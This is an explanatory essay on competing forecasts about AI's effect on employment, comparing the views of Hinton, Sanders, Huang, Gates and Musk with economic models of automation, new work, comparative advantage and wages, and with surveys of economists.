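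Hinton and Sanders disagree about slowing AI development. Semafor reported before the briefing that Sanders planned to call for a pause. Hinton told the Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and he appears to assume that development will continue. He said the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown were better than nothing but not enough. He and Sanders are closer on superintelligence, because Hinton signed the 2025 petition to ban its reckless development.

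Hinton and Sanders also differ on wealth. Hinton said the point of regulation is "not to stop people getting rich by developing things". He predicts that AI will enrich a few people and leave most worse off, so he presumably cares who gets the money, but he does not want safety rules to decide that. Sanders sees the enrichment of a few owners as a large part of the harm.

### Whether alarm about jobs is hype

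Sanders's critics on the left share his dislike of the AI companies but think he has believed their sales pitch. Muldowney (2025), in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, complains that his staff used ChatGPT "instead of using any real data", spoke to no workers who face displacement, and uncritically cited estimates from Amodei, Musk and the consulting firm McKinsey. The first complaint is slightly too strong, because the staff also used federal job counts and company filings, but every percentage behind the 97 million total did come from ChatGPT. The second matters more than it may seem, because a few nurses could have told the staff which of their tasks take five minutes and which take all night. Muldowney still supports several of the report's recommendations, including the 32-hour week and the robot tax.

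Much of this dispute is about how to treat the predictions of people who sell AI. Sanders treats them as admissions, saying in September 2026 that the technology's own builders "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity", as Common Dreams quoted him. His critics treat them as advertising. When Amodei warns that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, he may be sincere, but he is also telling employers that his product can do the work. The staff's own examples have this problem. They quote the startup Artisan, which urges companies to "stop hiring humans", but the slogan is no evidence that Artisan's software works. Still, a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a prediction false. Testing one requires looking at what AI systems can do and whether employers use them instead of people.

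On that test, Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, thinks Sanders is wrong. Scherer argues that language models only predict plausible text, whether or not it is true, and that companies cannot cut jobs through productivity gains that have not appeared. He cites a 2025 study in which AI tools made programmers 19% slower. This part of his case is weaker now, because coding tools have improved greatly since then. Systems that work by predicting text can evidently do valuable work. In September 2026, as Ma notes, Anthropic said its Claude model had helped discover an enzyme system with properties similar to those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

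Scherer's other points hold even if AI is capable. He says many companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and that employers use the threat of replacement to make people accept lower pay or harder work. If he is right, exaggerated warnings can harm workers before AI replaces anyone, because a union that believes the replacements are ready will ask for less. He also thinks the larger danger to jobs is a crash in AI investment, which could happen even if the technology succeeds, but more slowly than investors expect.

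By May 2026 some of these critics were also objecting to the new emphasis on loss of control. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, described Sanders's spring panel as the latest stop in a "descent into doomerism". Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* responds to the left's dismissals by arguing that disliking AI is different from ignoring it, and that people who ignore it cannot do anything about it. This is a good answer to those who expect AI to go away, but it is less effective against Muldowney and Scherer, who want politicians to act on the harms workers already report and on the investment bubble.

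### Objections from the right, and the alliance with Bannon

Republicans have mostly objected to the regulation Sanders wants. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) reports their argument that the United States should lead the world in AI and that too many rules could give China an advantage. This is a strong objection to a pause that binds only American companies. It is weaker against his ideas about ownership, because a company whose workers hold a fifth of the stock can train models as fast as before. Investors might, however, put in less money if they expected a smaller share of the profits.

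*No One Can Control the Future* (Mangu-Ward, 2026), an article in the magazine Reason, makes the libertarian objection that nobody can steer a technology like this. Its subtitle adds "Certainly not Bernie Sanders on AI". Sanders's staff had in effect already answered this objection in their report, where they wrote that choices will determine what AI does to workers and that corporate executives are making most of those choices now. Although executives cannot foresee all the results either, they still decide which workers to dismiss.

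Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, agrees with Sanders that AI should be restrained. Both men were on the program of a Washington gathering that pressed for AI guardrails on September 15, 2026, the day before the Senate briefing (CBS News, *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon*). *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that both consider unchecked AI dangerous and think Washington is acting too slowly. A person can believe both things without wanting workers to own a fifth of Amazon, which may be one reason Sanders now talks more about loss of control. An AI that nobody can control would threaten shareholders as well as workers, so people who oppose him on ownership can still support him on control.

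## What Jensen Huang, Bill Gates and Elon Musk predict about work

Sanders likes to support his warnings by quoting the billionaires he criticizes. In *The extraordinary opportunities and dangers that AI and robotics pose*, he wrote "Don't take it from me" before quoting Elon Musk and Bill Gates on the end of most human work, and then Hinton. Jensen Huang, Gates and Musk predict different things, and the published accounts of the event show Hinton agreeing with only one of them. Fortune's story, however, listed forecasts by all three and reported that Hinton considered them likely.

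### Which forecasts Sanders put to Hinton

Sanders cited Gates's prediction that humans won't be needed for most things and Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office work. Hinton replied that both forecasts "are probably right". Business Insider reported the exchange, and Briefly's *The godfather of AI doesn't think CEOs have thought about one big* reprints part of that report.

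Hinton was giving his own judgment in this answer, so it is better evidence of his opinion than the famous sentence about what seems "very likely to a large number of people". Responding to the point that AI fails at many things, he said that "AI currently does fail in some things" but is at a very early stage and "getting better very fast".

Combs reports that Sanders asked whether Musk and three other billionaires worried about unemployment, and The Georgetown Voice reports that he named Musk as an investor. Sanders does not read out a forecast by Musk or mention Huang in either account, or in the partial transcript that Hot Air published. He may have quoted Musk at some point in the hour, since he did so in his essay soon afterwards and, according to The Washington Times (2025), again in December. Still, the claim that Hinton thinks Musk is right comes from Fortune's paraphrase, with no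 quotation to support it.

Fortune's August 2026 headline was less accurate than the original because it removed Gates, whose forecast Hinton had endorsed, and kept Musk. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Says Future Jobs Won’t Come Close* overstated Hinton's endorsement, reporting that he had "reaffirmed" Huang's prediction as well.

Amodei's forecast, one of two that Hinton called probably right, gave a timeframe and an unemployment rate, which Gates's remark did not. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that the losses could come within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*, Amodei no longer fully supports that forecast and now says that automation may expand what people are responsible for.

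### Huang: tasks disappear and jobs remain

Huang runs Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use. Fore reports Huang's prediction that AI will transform every job and probably lead to a four-day week, but doesn't say when or where Huang made it. Huang explained his view of jobs more fully at a startup school in San Francisco on the last weekend of July 2026. "AI automates tasks away, but it doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs," he said, and he called the story that AI destroys jobs "exactly backwards".

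Huang reasons that every job has a purpose, which workers serve through many tasks. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the purpose remains and the worker has more time for it. His example is radiology, a profession that Hinton once expected AI to take over. Huang said that hospitals have long backlogs of patients, so if AI speeds up the reading of scans, they can admit more people and then need more nurses and radiologists.

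Suppose reading scans takes 60% of a radiologist's hours and AI takes over all of it. Each radiologist can then handle two and a half times as many patients. If that many patients are waiting, the hospital keeps all its radiologists, as Hinton expects for doctors in general. It also has to hire more nurses, because AI has barely changed their work. Huang's argument is strongest when AI does part of a service that many people are still waiting for.

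It is less convincing as a rule for all jobs, because the purpose of a job can outlast the job. Streets still need light at night, but cities no longer employ lamplighters. Huang allows for this with the word "necessarily". His stronger claim, that AI will bring more jobs overall, depends on demand growing in most of the economy as it does in an overbooked hospital, and economists have long argued about when that happens.

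Huang seems to disagree with Hinton more about what AI will do to jobs than about how fast it will improve. Prokerala's *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026) reports that in early September Huang told the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that the idea of AI eliminating all jobs was "just nonsense". In the same conversation he predicted that the world could reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, within the next few years. But he doesn't think a company could become more productive overnight just by installing it, because someone would still have to give the AI a purpose, context and information.

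A new employee needs those things too, and learns most of them by asking. An AI as capable as a person could presumably do the same. Even if people must always set the goals, a firm might need ten people for that rather than ten thousand. Huang may mean something less than Hinton does by general intelligence, since he also said that elements of it had effectively arrived. That would make his forecast easier to defend.

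His two promises, a shorter week and more ambitious work, conflict less than they might appear to. If output per hour doubled, people could work four days instead of five and still produce 60% more. But someone has to decide how much of the gain becomes time off, and an employer may prefer to give none.

The only number Huang has offered is "hundreds of thousands" of new jobs, as reported in Fore (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*. He expects some of them to suit people who want to "make things with their hands". Half a million jobs would be only about a third of 1% of American payroll employment. If AI displaced many millions of people, almost all the replacement jobs would have to come from existing employers that grew, like the hospitals in his example.

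### Gates: many jobs disappear for good

Gates said on *The Tonight Show* in February 2025 that humans would not be needed "for most things". Sanders summarizes the remark as covering manufacturing, deliveries and farming within a decade. Gates was less sure about the timing by that summer, when he said that experts could not tell whether AI would replace people in one year or ten, according to *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that ‘surprises’ him* (Coacci, 2025). In a letter that Pringle (2026) reported in January, Gates said he expected AI's effect on the job market to grow over the next five years and asked governments to use 2026 to prepare.

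Gates's fullest statement is an essay of nearly 6,000 words, published on his personal website on August 26, 2026. The warning was new that month, unlike Hinton's remarks. Fortune (2026) lists three major risks from the essay, the first being that "many jobs will disappear forever". According to the trade magazine RCPmag (2026), Gates expects entry-level and mid-level jobs to be the most vulnerable, including those in sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work, and robots to follow by the end of the decade. The forecast depends on AI becoming reliable enough to work without supervision.

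Gates expects the change to be quick because office workers can give an AI instructions in ordinary language. They had to learn how to operate earlier computer systems, which slowed adoption. With AI, an employer has much less retraining to do first.

Gates clearly means more by "many jobs will disappear forever" than the literal claim, which is weaker than "most things". Many jobs, such as elevator operator, have already disappeared forever without leaving a country short of work. In an interview for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he said that this time is "totally different", which is almost what Hinton said at Georgetown. He also wants societies to reserve some work for people.

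He calls these jobs "Human Reserved". According to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), he compares them to nature reserves, land that a country could develop but chooses not to. He suggested childcare and jury service. He would also protect teaching and medicine as professions but let their members use AI. The idea makes little sense unless he expects new jobs to be scarce, since nobody needs to reserve work for people whom employers are competing to hire.

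Hinton assumes that firms will use whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. Law or custom takes away that choice when a job is reserved for people, so Gates could agree with Hinton about what machines will be able to do and still think that some jobs will remain. Someone would have to pay for those jobs, though. If a robot nursery cost a quarter as much as a human one, parents or taxpayers would pay the difference every year.

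Gates leaves open who will gain from AI. He writes that it will be "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reports that he thinks the result depends on what people do now. In *Guest essay*, a repost of part of his text, Gates says that answering such questions should be "the world's top priority" and that the world is not preparing.

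### Musk: work becomes optional

Musk said in May 2024 at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, that "probably none of us will have a job." In the version Sanders quotes, Musk added that anyone who wanted a job "that's kind of like a hobby" could have one, while AI and robots would supply any goods and services people wanted. In the version in Fortune's story, most people won't have to work at all in "less than 20 years", which means before the end of 2045, counting from December 2025. Fore doesn't say where this version comes from either.

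The case for this future starts with the fact that most people work because they need to buy things that other people make. If robots could grow food, build houses and assemble more robots, those things might cost little more than the energy and materials in them. A person could then live well on a very small income. By September 2026 Musk was saying that money might "not even matter", according to *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future* (Fore, 2026). He also advised young people to study the arts, sciences and engineering so that they would know what to ask the machines for.

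Strictly speaking, Musk was not predicting mass unemployment, because unemployment figures generally count only people who are looking for work, and in his future nobody needs to. The same machines could leave as many people without jobs in Musk's future as in Hinton's, but recorded unemployment would be almost zero in Musk's and very high in Hinton's.

Musk's date is hard to reconcile with his plans for robots. According to Common Dreams, Sanders says Musk wants to make a million a year. If Tesla, Musk's car company, reached that rate at the end of 2027 and stayed there, it would have made about 18 million by the end of 2045. Even if each robot worked around the clock and did the work of three people, that would cover 54 million jobs, about a third of the American total and a small fraction of the world's. Software could take over much office work without robots, and other companies will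 build robots too, but production would still have to grow far beyond a million a year for work to become optional everywhere by then.

More recently, Musk has sounded much like Huang. He argued at a White House event in late September 2026 that AI would transform work and increase demand for human labor, according to Hilotin (2026) in *Elon Musk*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* that he compared the change to past technological shifts and expected jobs to evolve. Hinton rejects that comparison. It is also hard to see why demand for labor would rise if nobody needed to work.

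He may have been describing two stages, with more work at first and none later. Sina Finance's *AI都要抢工作了* (2026) ("AI is about to take our jobs") reports that he gave examples of the first stage at Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3. An Uber driver would manage a fleet of self-driving cars, and a builder would lead a team of robots. The article carries a notice that it was generated by AI, so the details need confirmation. If the examples are right, the first stage would require enormous growth in demand. If each driver ran a fleet of 20 cars, passengers would have to take 20 times as many rides to keep all the drivers employed. An AI that can drive the cars may also soon be able to manage the fleet.

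### Where the four men part

| | What happens to jobs | By when | Who gains | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | AI changes every job and removes tasks; the number of jobs grows | Already under way; no end date | Workers and firms that use AI to do more | Demand grows at least as fast as productivity, and AI still needs many people to direct it |
| Gates | Many disappear forever, entry-level and mid-level ones first; people keep some by choice | Growing effect from 2026 to 2031, with robots by about 2030 | Everyone or a few, depending on policy | AI works reliably without supervision |
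| Musk | Work becomes optional, perhaps after a period of higher demand for labor | Before the end of 2045 | Everyone | Robots become cheap and capable, and people without wages still get what the robots make |
| Hinton | Massive unemployment, with far fewer new jobs than lost ones | No date | A small, rich minority | AI can do nearly any job for less than a person, and firms and governments behave as they do now |

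Musk's earlier forecasts of what AI will be able to do are nearly the same as Hinton's. Both men expect AI and robots to become able to do almost any job, and neither expects enough new work to replace what people lose. Hinton also shares some of Musk's hopes for the technology. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), he was asked whether he would go back and stop AI from developing. He said he didn't know, because unlike nuclear weapons it "can do tremendous good in health care and education".

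Musk and Hinton disagree about who would receive the income. In an economy that produces 100 units a year, workers might get 60 as wages and owners 40 as profit. If robots doubled output to 200 and took every job, and nothing else changed, the owners would have all 200 and the former workers would have nothing. This is an extreme version of Hinton's forecast. If the owners handed over 80, the former workers would be a third richer than before and the owners would still have three times what they started with. The economy could therefore afford the future Musk predicts, but automation alone would not transfer that income to the former workers.

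Musk's answer is a "universal high income", which someone would have to pay for. Falling prices would help, since a family can manage on less if robots make food and clothes almost free. But robots cannot create more land in central London, and a person with no income cannot buy even a very cheap coat. Hinton has the better argument here because he expects current ownership rules to continue, and Musk has not explained what would change them.

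Huang disagrees with both Musk's promise and Hinton's warning because he thinks that most people will go on earning wages. If he is right, the question of how to support a population without jobs won't arise. Gates is closest to Hinton on jobs, but he treats the division of the gains as undecided. He wrote in his January letter that "in a mathematical sense" it should be possible to share out AI's new capabilities so that everyone benefits.

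### What each man stands to gain from being believed

Gates co-founded Microsoft, one of the companies pushing AI that could replace workers, and a warning that AI can do most jobs also makes the product sound capable. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that his essay proposes new taxes and bans, some of which could cost companies like Microsoft money. GeekWire notes that he has been impatient for the future to arrive for more than five decades. His alarm is a departure from that, which is some reason to think he is sincere, though he could still be wrong.

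Musk has a more direct interest, because investors who believe that robots will do most of the world's work have a reason to pay more for shares in a company that plans to sell robots. The promise of plenty for everyone also makes robots more welcome to people whose jobs they might take. Sanders responds only to the prediction that robots will do the work, and says in the Common Dreams report that a robot is there "to replace a union worker".

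Huang's company, Nvidia, sells components that Digital Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) calls essential to developing tools like ChatGPT. In his conversation with Lutnick, he urged "every country, every company" to build its own intelligence, which would require buying many chips. Nvidia can sell those chips whether buyers want to help their workers or replace them, so its sales don't depend on Huang being right about jobs. He gains more if the public isn't afraid of AI, because frightened voters might support limits on AI or on the data centers that house Nvidia's chips.

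Huang and Musk both profit when AI spreads, but Huang says it will create jobs, while Musk has said it will leave none. Their financial interests explain why both sound cheerful, but don't help determine which of them is right about work.

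## The economists' case that new work replaces old work

Many economists share Huang's view that machines can take over tasks without reducing the number of jobs, and have worked out fairly precisely when this happens. The historical record mostly supports them. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes a 1978 BBC documentary about microprocessors, the chips that made small, cheap computers possible. Announcing it, the BBC predicted that the chips would "cost millions of jobs" and asked, "Must we accept the widespread unemployment to come?" Computers eliminated much clerical and factory work but did not leave rich countries permanently short of jobs.

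Hinton's answer is that AI could also do whatever new jobs appear, which no earlier machine could.

### Why the amount of work is not fixed

Economists use "lump of labour fallacy" to mean the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. The standard reply, as in The Economist's *Mass unemployment induced by AI would be unprecedented*, is that technology displaces some people but enriches others, whose spending creates new jobs. Suppose software lets an insurance company handle claims with half the staff, and competition forces it to cut premiums by $200 a year. Its customers may spend the $200 on restaurant meals, and restaurants then need more cooks. If the company keeps the savings, its shareholders can spend or invest them.

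This reply refutes the argument that automation must destroy jobs because there is only so much work to do. But Hinton's objection is that machines could do the new work too. If robots cook the restaurant meals, the customers' $200 creates demand for robots and hardly any for cooks.

### Where new jobs have come from

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measures how much new work has appeared in the United States since 1940. The Census Bureau keeps an index of about 35,000 job titles that people write on census forms, and adds a title once it is distinct and common enough. The researchers compared successive editions and discarded entries that only renamed an old job. The additions include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970 and sommelier in 2010. The researchers estimate that roughly 60% of employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. The share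 was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work.

These figures are approximate because the bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. If 30 of an occupation's 50 titles are new, the researchers assign 60% of its workers to new work, even though a new title may have fewer holders than an old one. Some of the new work is also an old activity that became a specialty. Waiters, for example, recommended wine long before 2010. Still, hardly anyone in 1940 could have listed the jobs that most Americans would hold in 2018, so our inability to list the jobs of 2050 is not evidence that there will be none.

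The study's findings about the causes of new work are less reassuring. Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers did, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces. For example, a mail-processing machine counted as automation because it resembles the work of mail handlers. A method of strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation because it gives nail technicians something new to sell. Employment grew and new job titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents reduced employment and did not lead to new titles.

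New work has come from growing demand and from inventions other than the machines that destroy old work, so those machines don't automatically bring it. When Chinese imports reduced demand for what some American occupations produced, fewer new job titles appeared in those occupations. Autor and colleagues also find signs that automation has destroyed jobs faster since 1980 while augmentation has not created them faster, although they caution that their measures are too imprecise to settle this. Over the same period, new work for people without college degrees shifted from middle-paid factory and office jobs towards low-paid personal and health services.

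Wages in new work depend on how rare the necessary skills are. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new work offsets automation partly by creating expertise that earns a premium. They trace a large amount of this new work to the 1940s, when the US government paid for a vast expansion of research and manufacturing. "Wherever we make new investments, we end up getting new specializations," David Autor says in MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers*.

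The Census Bureau added "cybersecurity analyst" to its index in 2018, and analysts are well paid because the work takes years to learn. If AI could do any new job from the first day, as Hinton's argument implies, that premium would disappear.

### The task model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the model that most economists now use to think about automation. Production consists of tasks, and a firm gives each one to a worker or a machine. In the version they set out in Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, technology affects the demand for labor in three ways:

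1. Machines take over tasks that people used to do. This is the displacement effect.
2. Production becomes cheaper, so customers buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines don't do. This is the productivity effect.
3. New tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines. This is the reinstatement effect.

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, people do 60 of them, and workers therefore receive 60% of all income. If machines take over ten of those tasks, the workers' share falls to 50%. Total pay then falls if output rises by less than 20%, and grows if output rises by more. Machines only slightly cheaper than the people they replace are therefore the worst for workers, because they displace just as many people but add little to output. If ten new tasks for people later replace ten that machines did, the workers' share returns to 60%.

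The model doesn't guarantee that the new tasks will arrive in time. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work* (2026) reports that the share of US national income that goes to workers has declined 10% since the early 2000s. In defining the third effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have an advantage in the new tasks, but Hinton doubts that any such tasks will exist.

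### When cheaper products need more workers

The productivity effect depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If a 1% price cut raises sales by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5.

Suppose a product takes 10 hours of labor, a firm sells 1,000 units, and labor is the only cost. AI then cuts the labor to 5 hours per unit, and the price halves. If demand has a constant elasticity *e*, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^*e*. Each unit takes half as many hours, so total hours change by a factor of 2^*e* ÷ 2.

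| Elasticity | Units sold | Hours per unit | Total hours | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 5 | 7,070 | 29% fewer |
| 1 | 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | None |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 5 | 14,140 | 41% more |

Hinton's optimism about doctors' jobs corresponds to an elasticity of at least 1.

The example is a little optimistic about jobs, because labor is rarely the only cost. If wages make up half the price and other costs stay the same, halving the labor cuts the price by only a quarter. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 54% and total hours fall by 23%. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 to keep everyone employed. Demand also weakens as people get enough of a product. A household might buy twice as much legal advice if it could afford to, but probably not a hundred times as much.

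Higher sales can make up for automation only while some human work remains. If AI cuts the labor per sale from 10 hours to 6 minutes, sales must rise a hundredfold to keep total hours the same. If AI cuts that labor to zero, total hours are zero however much customers buy. Huang's hospital example is therefore consistent with Hinton's automated economy, because AI does only part of the hospital's work and Hinton describes an economy where it does everything.

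### Why comparative advantage guarantees a job but not a wage

People might keep some work even if AI were better than them at everything. The economist David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making every product, and the same reasoning applies to people and machines.

Suppose a server can write 100 contracts or teach ten lessons in an hour, and a person can write one contract or teach one lesson. The server is better at both. But having the server teach ten lessons means 100 fewer contracts, while having ten people teach them means only ten fewer. If the people teach and the server writes, the economy gets just as many lessons and 90 more contracts than if they swapped jobs. Economists say the people have a comparative advantage in teaching because they give up fewer contracts for each lesson.

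Comparative advantage keeps people employed only if computing power is scarce. If there were enough servers to write every contract and teach every lesson that anyone wanted, nobody would gain by freeing a server from teaching. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the common comparison that people will be to AI as ants are to people. Even if the gap were that large, limited computing power used for one task would be unavailable for another, so people could still be worth hiring to free up some of it.

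But employers may not pay them much. If the server rents for $40 an hour, a lesson from it costs $4, and no school will pay a person more than that. If the rent falls to $4 an hour, the most a teacher can earn is 40 cents a lesson. The teacher still has a comparative advantage and, strictly speaking, a job, but it doesn't pay enough to live on.

Falling wages can also lead to unemployment. An employer can't legally hire someone for 40 cents an hour in a country with a higher minimum wage, and people with savings or benefits would refuse the job. In a May 2026 poll by the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago, José Scheinkman of Columbia University said he expected AI to raise unemployment in countries where wages are rigid, and to make wages stagnate or fall elsewhere. If the only jobs left pay less than people can live on, displaced workers would experience what Hinton describes,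 even though he is wrong in theory that there are no other jobs.

### What models of human-level AI predict for wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models what would happen to wages if computers could eventually do all economically valuable work, including physical and social work, and the supply of computing power kept growing. He grants Hinton's premise about what AI can do, so his model is a better test of Hinton's conclusion than the historical record. Restrepo has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025, which he discloses in the paper.

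Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, is essential for growth. An economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics. He finds that AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though some people may do it too. Ricardo's principle does not mean that any of it will be reserved for people, because if only people produced energy, for example, the fixed number of workers would limit the growth of the whole economy. Energy would become so expensive that it would be worth using computers to produce it.

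Once AI does all the bottleneck work, the value of a person's labor is the computing power it saves. In the simplest case, where AI can profitably do everything, Restrepo's result is

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power that would be needed to replace all its workers, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. Together the workers earn *A* × *H*, which stops growing, and their share of income is *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*). If *H* is 20 and *Q* is 100, workers receive 17% of income. When *Q* reaches 1,000 they receive 2%, and at 10,000 only 0.2%, although their wages have not fallen. The owners of the computers receive the rest.

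How soon this happens depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. Restrepo estimates that all the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second, and that one human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18. On those figures, today's computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so replacing billions of workers would require enormous growth in computing. But the comparison may be a poor guide to job losses, because an AI doesn't need to imitate a whole brain to do tasks such as processing invoices.

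Restrepo also finds that average wages would be higher than before AI. Suppose a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people do now. They would produce as much as they did before. In a competitive economy, workers are already employed where they add the most to output, so they must earn at least that much outside the zone. Restrepo says the argument fails if people need other scarce resources, such as land or energy, and have to compete with AI for them. The result also applies only to the average wage, so accountants, for example, could lose most of their pay even as the average rose.

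Restrepo shows how this could happen to a particular occupation. If computing power is the main limit on automation, AI takes over tasks gradually and people move to others. If computing power is plentiful and the main limit is what AI can do, each breakthrough can displace people at once. When AI learns the last task that workers with a certain skill can do, their wages drop suddenly because, as in Hinton's account, they have nothing else to move to. But Restrepo's model has no unemployment, because wages fall until employers want to hire everyone. We therefore can't use it to predict whether people would take the jobs at those wages.

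In April, Fortune (2026) reported the most hopeful part of Restrepo's paper, that much of what people do may never be important enough to automate. But according to Restrepo, people keep this work because so many of them are available to do it that their wages stay below the cost of the computing power that would replace them. A waiter might therefore keep the job but never get a raise, even in a much richer economy.

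Other economists have changed some of the assumptions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that mathematics is easy for computers and walking around a cluttered room is hard. It concludes that if essential physical tasks take far more computing power than mental ones, people could go on doing the physical ones for a long time and keep a share of income. This is the economic version of Hinton's advice to become a plumber. But the advantage is temporary if computing power keeps growing and robots can eventually do the work.

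Anton Korinek is more pessimistic about wages than Restrepo. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his 2024 model of an economy after human-level AI, in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income. Restrepo's own caveats suggest that wages could collapse if workers lost the last tasks for which their skills are scarce, or if AI outbid them for resources they need.

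But wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the fall in workers' share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that reduced their share also raised output. If output per worker rises from $100,000 to $200,000 while the workers' share falls from 60% to 50%, average pay rises from $60,000 to $100,000. Autor and Kausik find that the United States and 11 other industrialized countries could all automate further and raise wages. Beyond some point, however, more automation lowers wages. If the workers' share fell to 5%, output per worker would have to reach $1.2 million to keep average pay at $60,000.

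*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) states the conditions more exactly. They depend on how easily AI can replace labor, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2, firms use 2% more AI per worker when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor. In this model, more AI reduces workers' share of income if the elasticity is above 1, but reduces wages only if it is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. If α is one third and the elasticity is between 1 and 3, more AI raises wages but reduces workers' share of income.

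Hinton's premise implies that AI will become a perfect substitute for labor, which makes the elasticity of substitution infinite. More AI would then reduce wages, because people would share the existing buildings and machinery with a growing number of AI workers. Restrepo's simplest case leaves out ordinary capital, so wages do not fall this way. Even if AI can replace people completely, then, whether wages fall depends partly on how quickly the economy can build the buildings, machinery and other capital that workers use.

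### What economists expect

Most economists are unsure whether AI will cause unemployment. In May 2026 the Kent Clark Center asked its panel of prominent American economists whether AI would lead to "a substantial increase in the unemployment rates in advanced countries" over the next ten years. *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) reports that, with answers weighted by each economist's confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, 9% agreed, 23% disagreed and 2% strongly disagreed. More of them expected AI to lower pay, with 51% agreeing or strongly agreeing that it would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers and only 13% disagreeing.

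Some economists who doubt there will be mass unemployment still expect people to lose their work. Erik Hurst of the University of Chicago said that when technology has displaced labor in the past, the effect has appeared in participation rates rather than unemployment rates. The participation rate is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, so it falls when people give up looking. James Stock of Harvard also thought a fall in participation was more likely than a rise in unemployment. Acemoglu wrote that AI could develop in a way that avoids unemployment, but "that's not what is pursued". His position is closer to Sanders's than to Huang's, since Sanders also blames the companies' choices.

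European economists were similarly divided when the Kent Clark Center asked them about unemployment in the United States and Western Europe. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics saw little evidence that automation raises unemployment in the long run. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, replied that "history is not necessarily a guide this time".

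Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, as well as AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. They asked for numerical forecasts, including some that assumed rapid progress, meaning that by 2030 AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks while matching them on cost and reliability. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecasts are below, and the last row is a rough calculation from the two above it.

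| | Early 2025 | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation rate | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Share of adults with a job | 60% | 55% | 52% |

An unemployment rate of 6% is ordinary in a weak economy and far from anything Hinton could mean by "massive". The fall in participation is more serious. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall under rapid progress to AI, or around 10 million lost jobs, and the rest mainly to trends such as aging. Some of those people would be happy to retire early, but others would still want work and would not be counted in the unemployment rate.

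The forecasts also range widely around these medians. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress, they found about a one-in-seven chance of a participation rate below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce. The sample is small and may be unusual, since only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but this can't correct for every way people willing to spend eight hours on a survey differ from everyone else.

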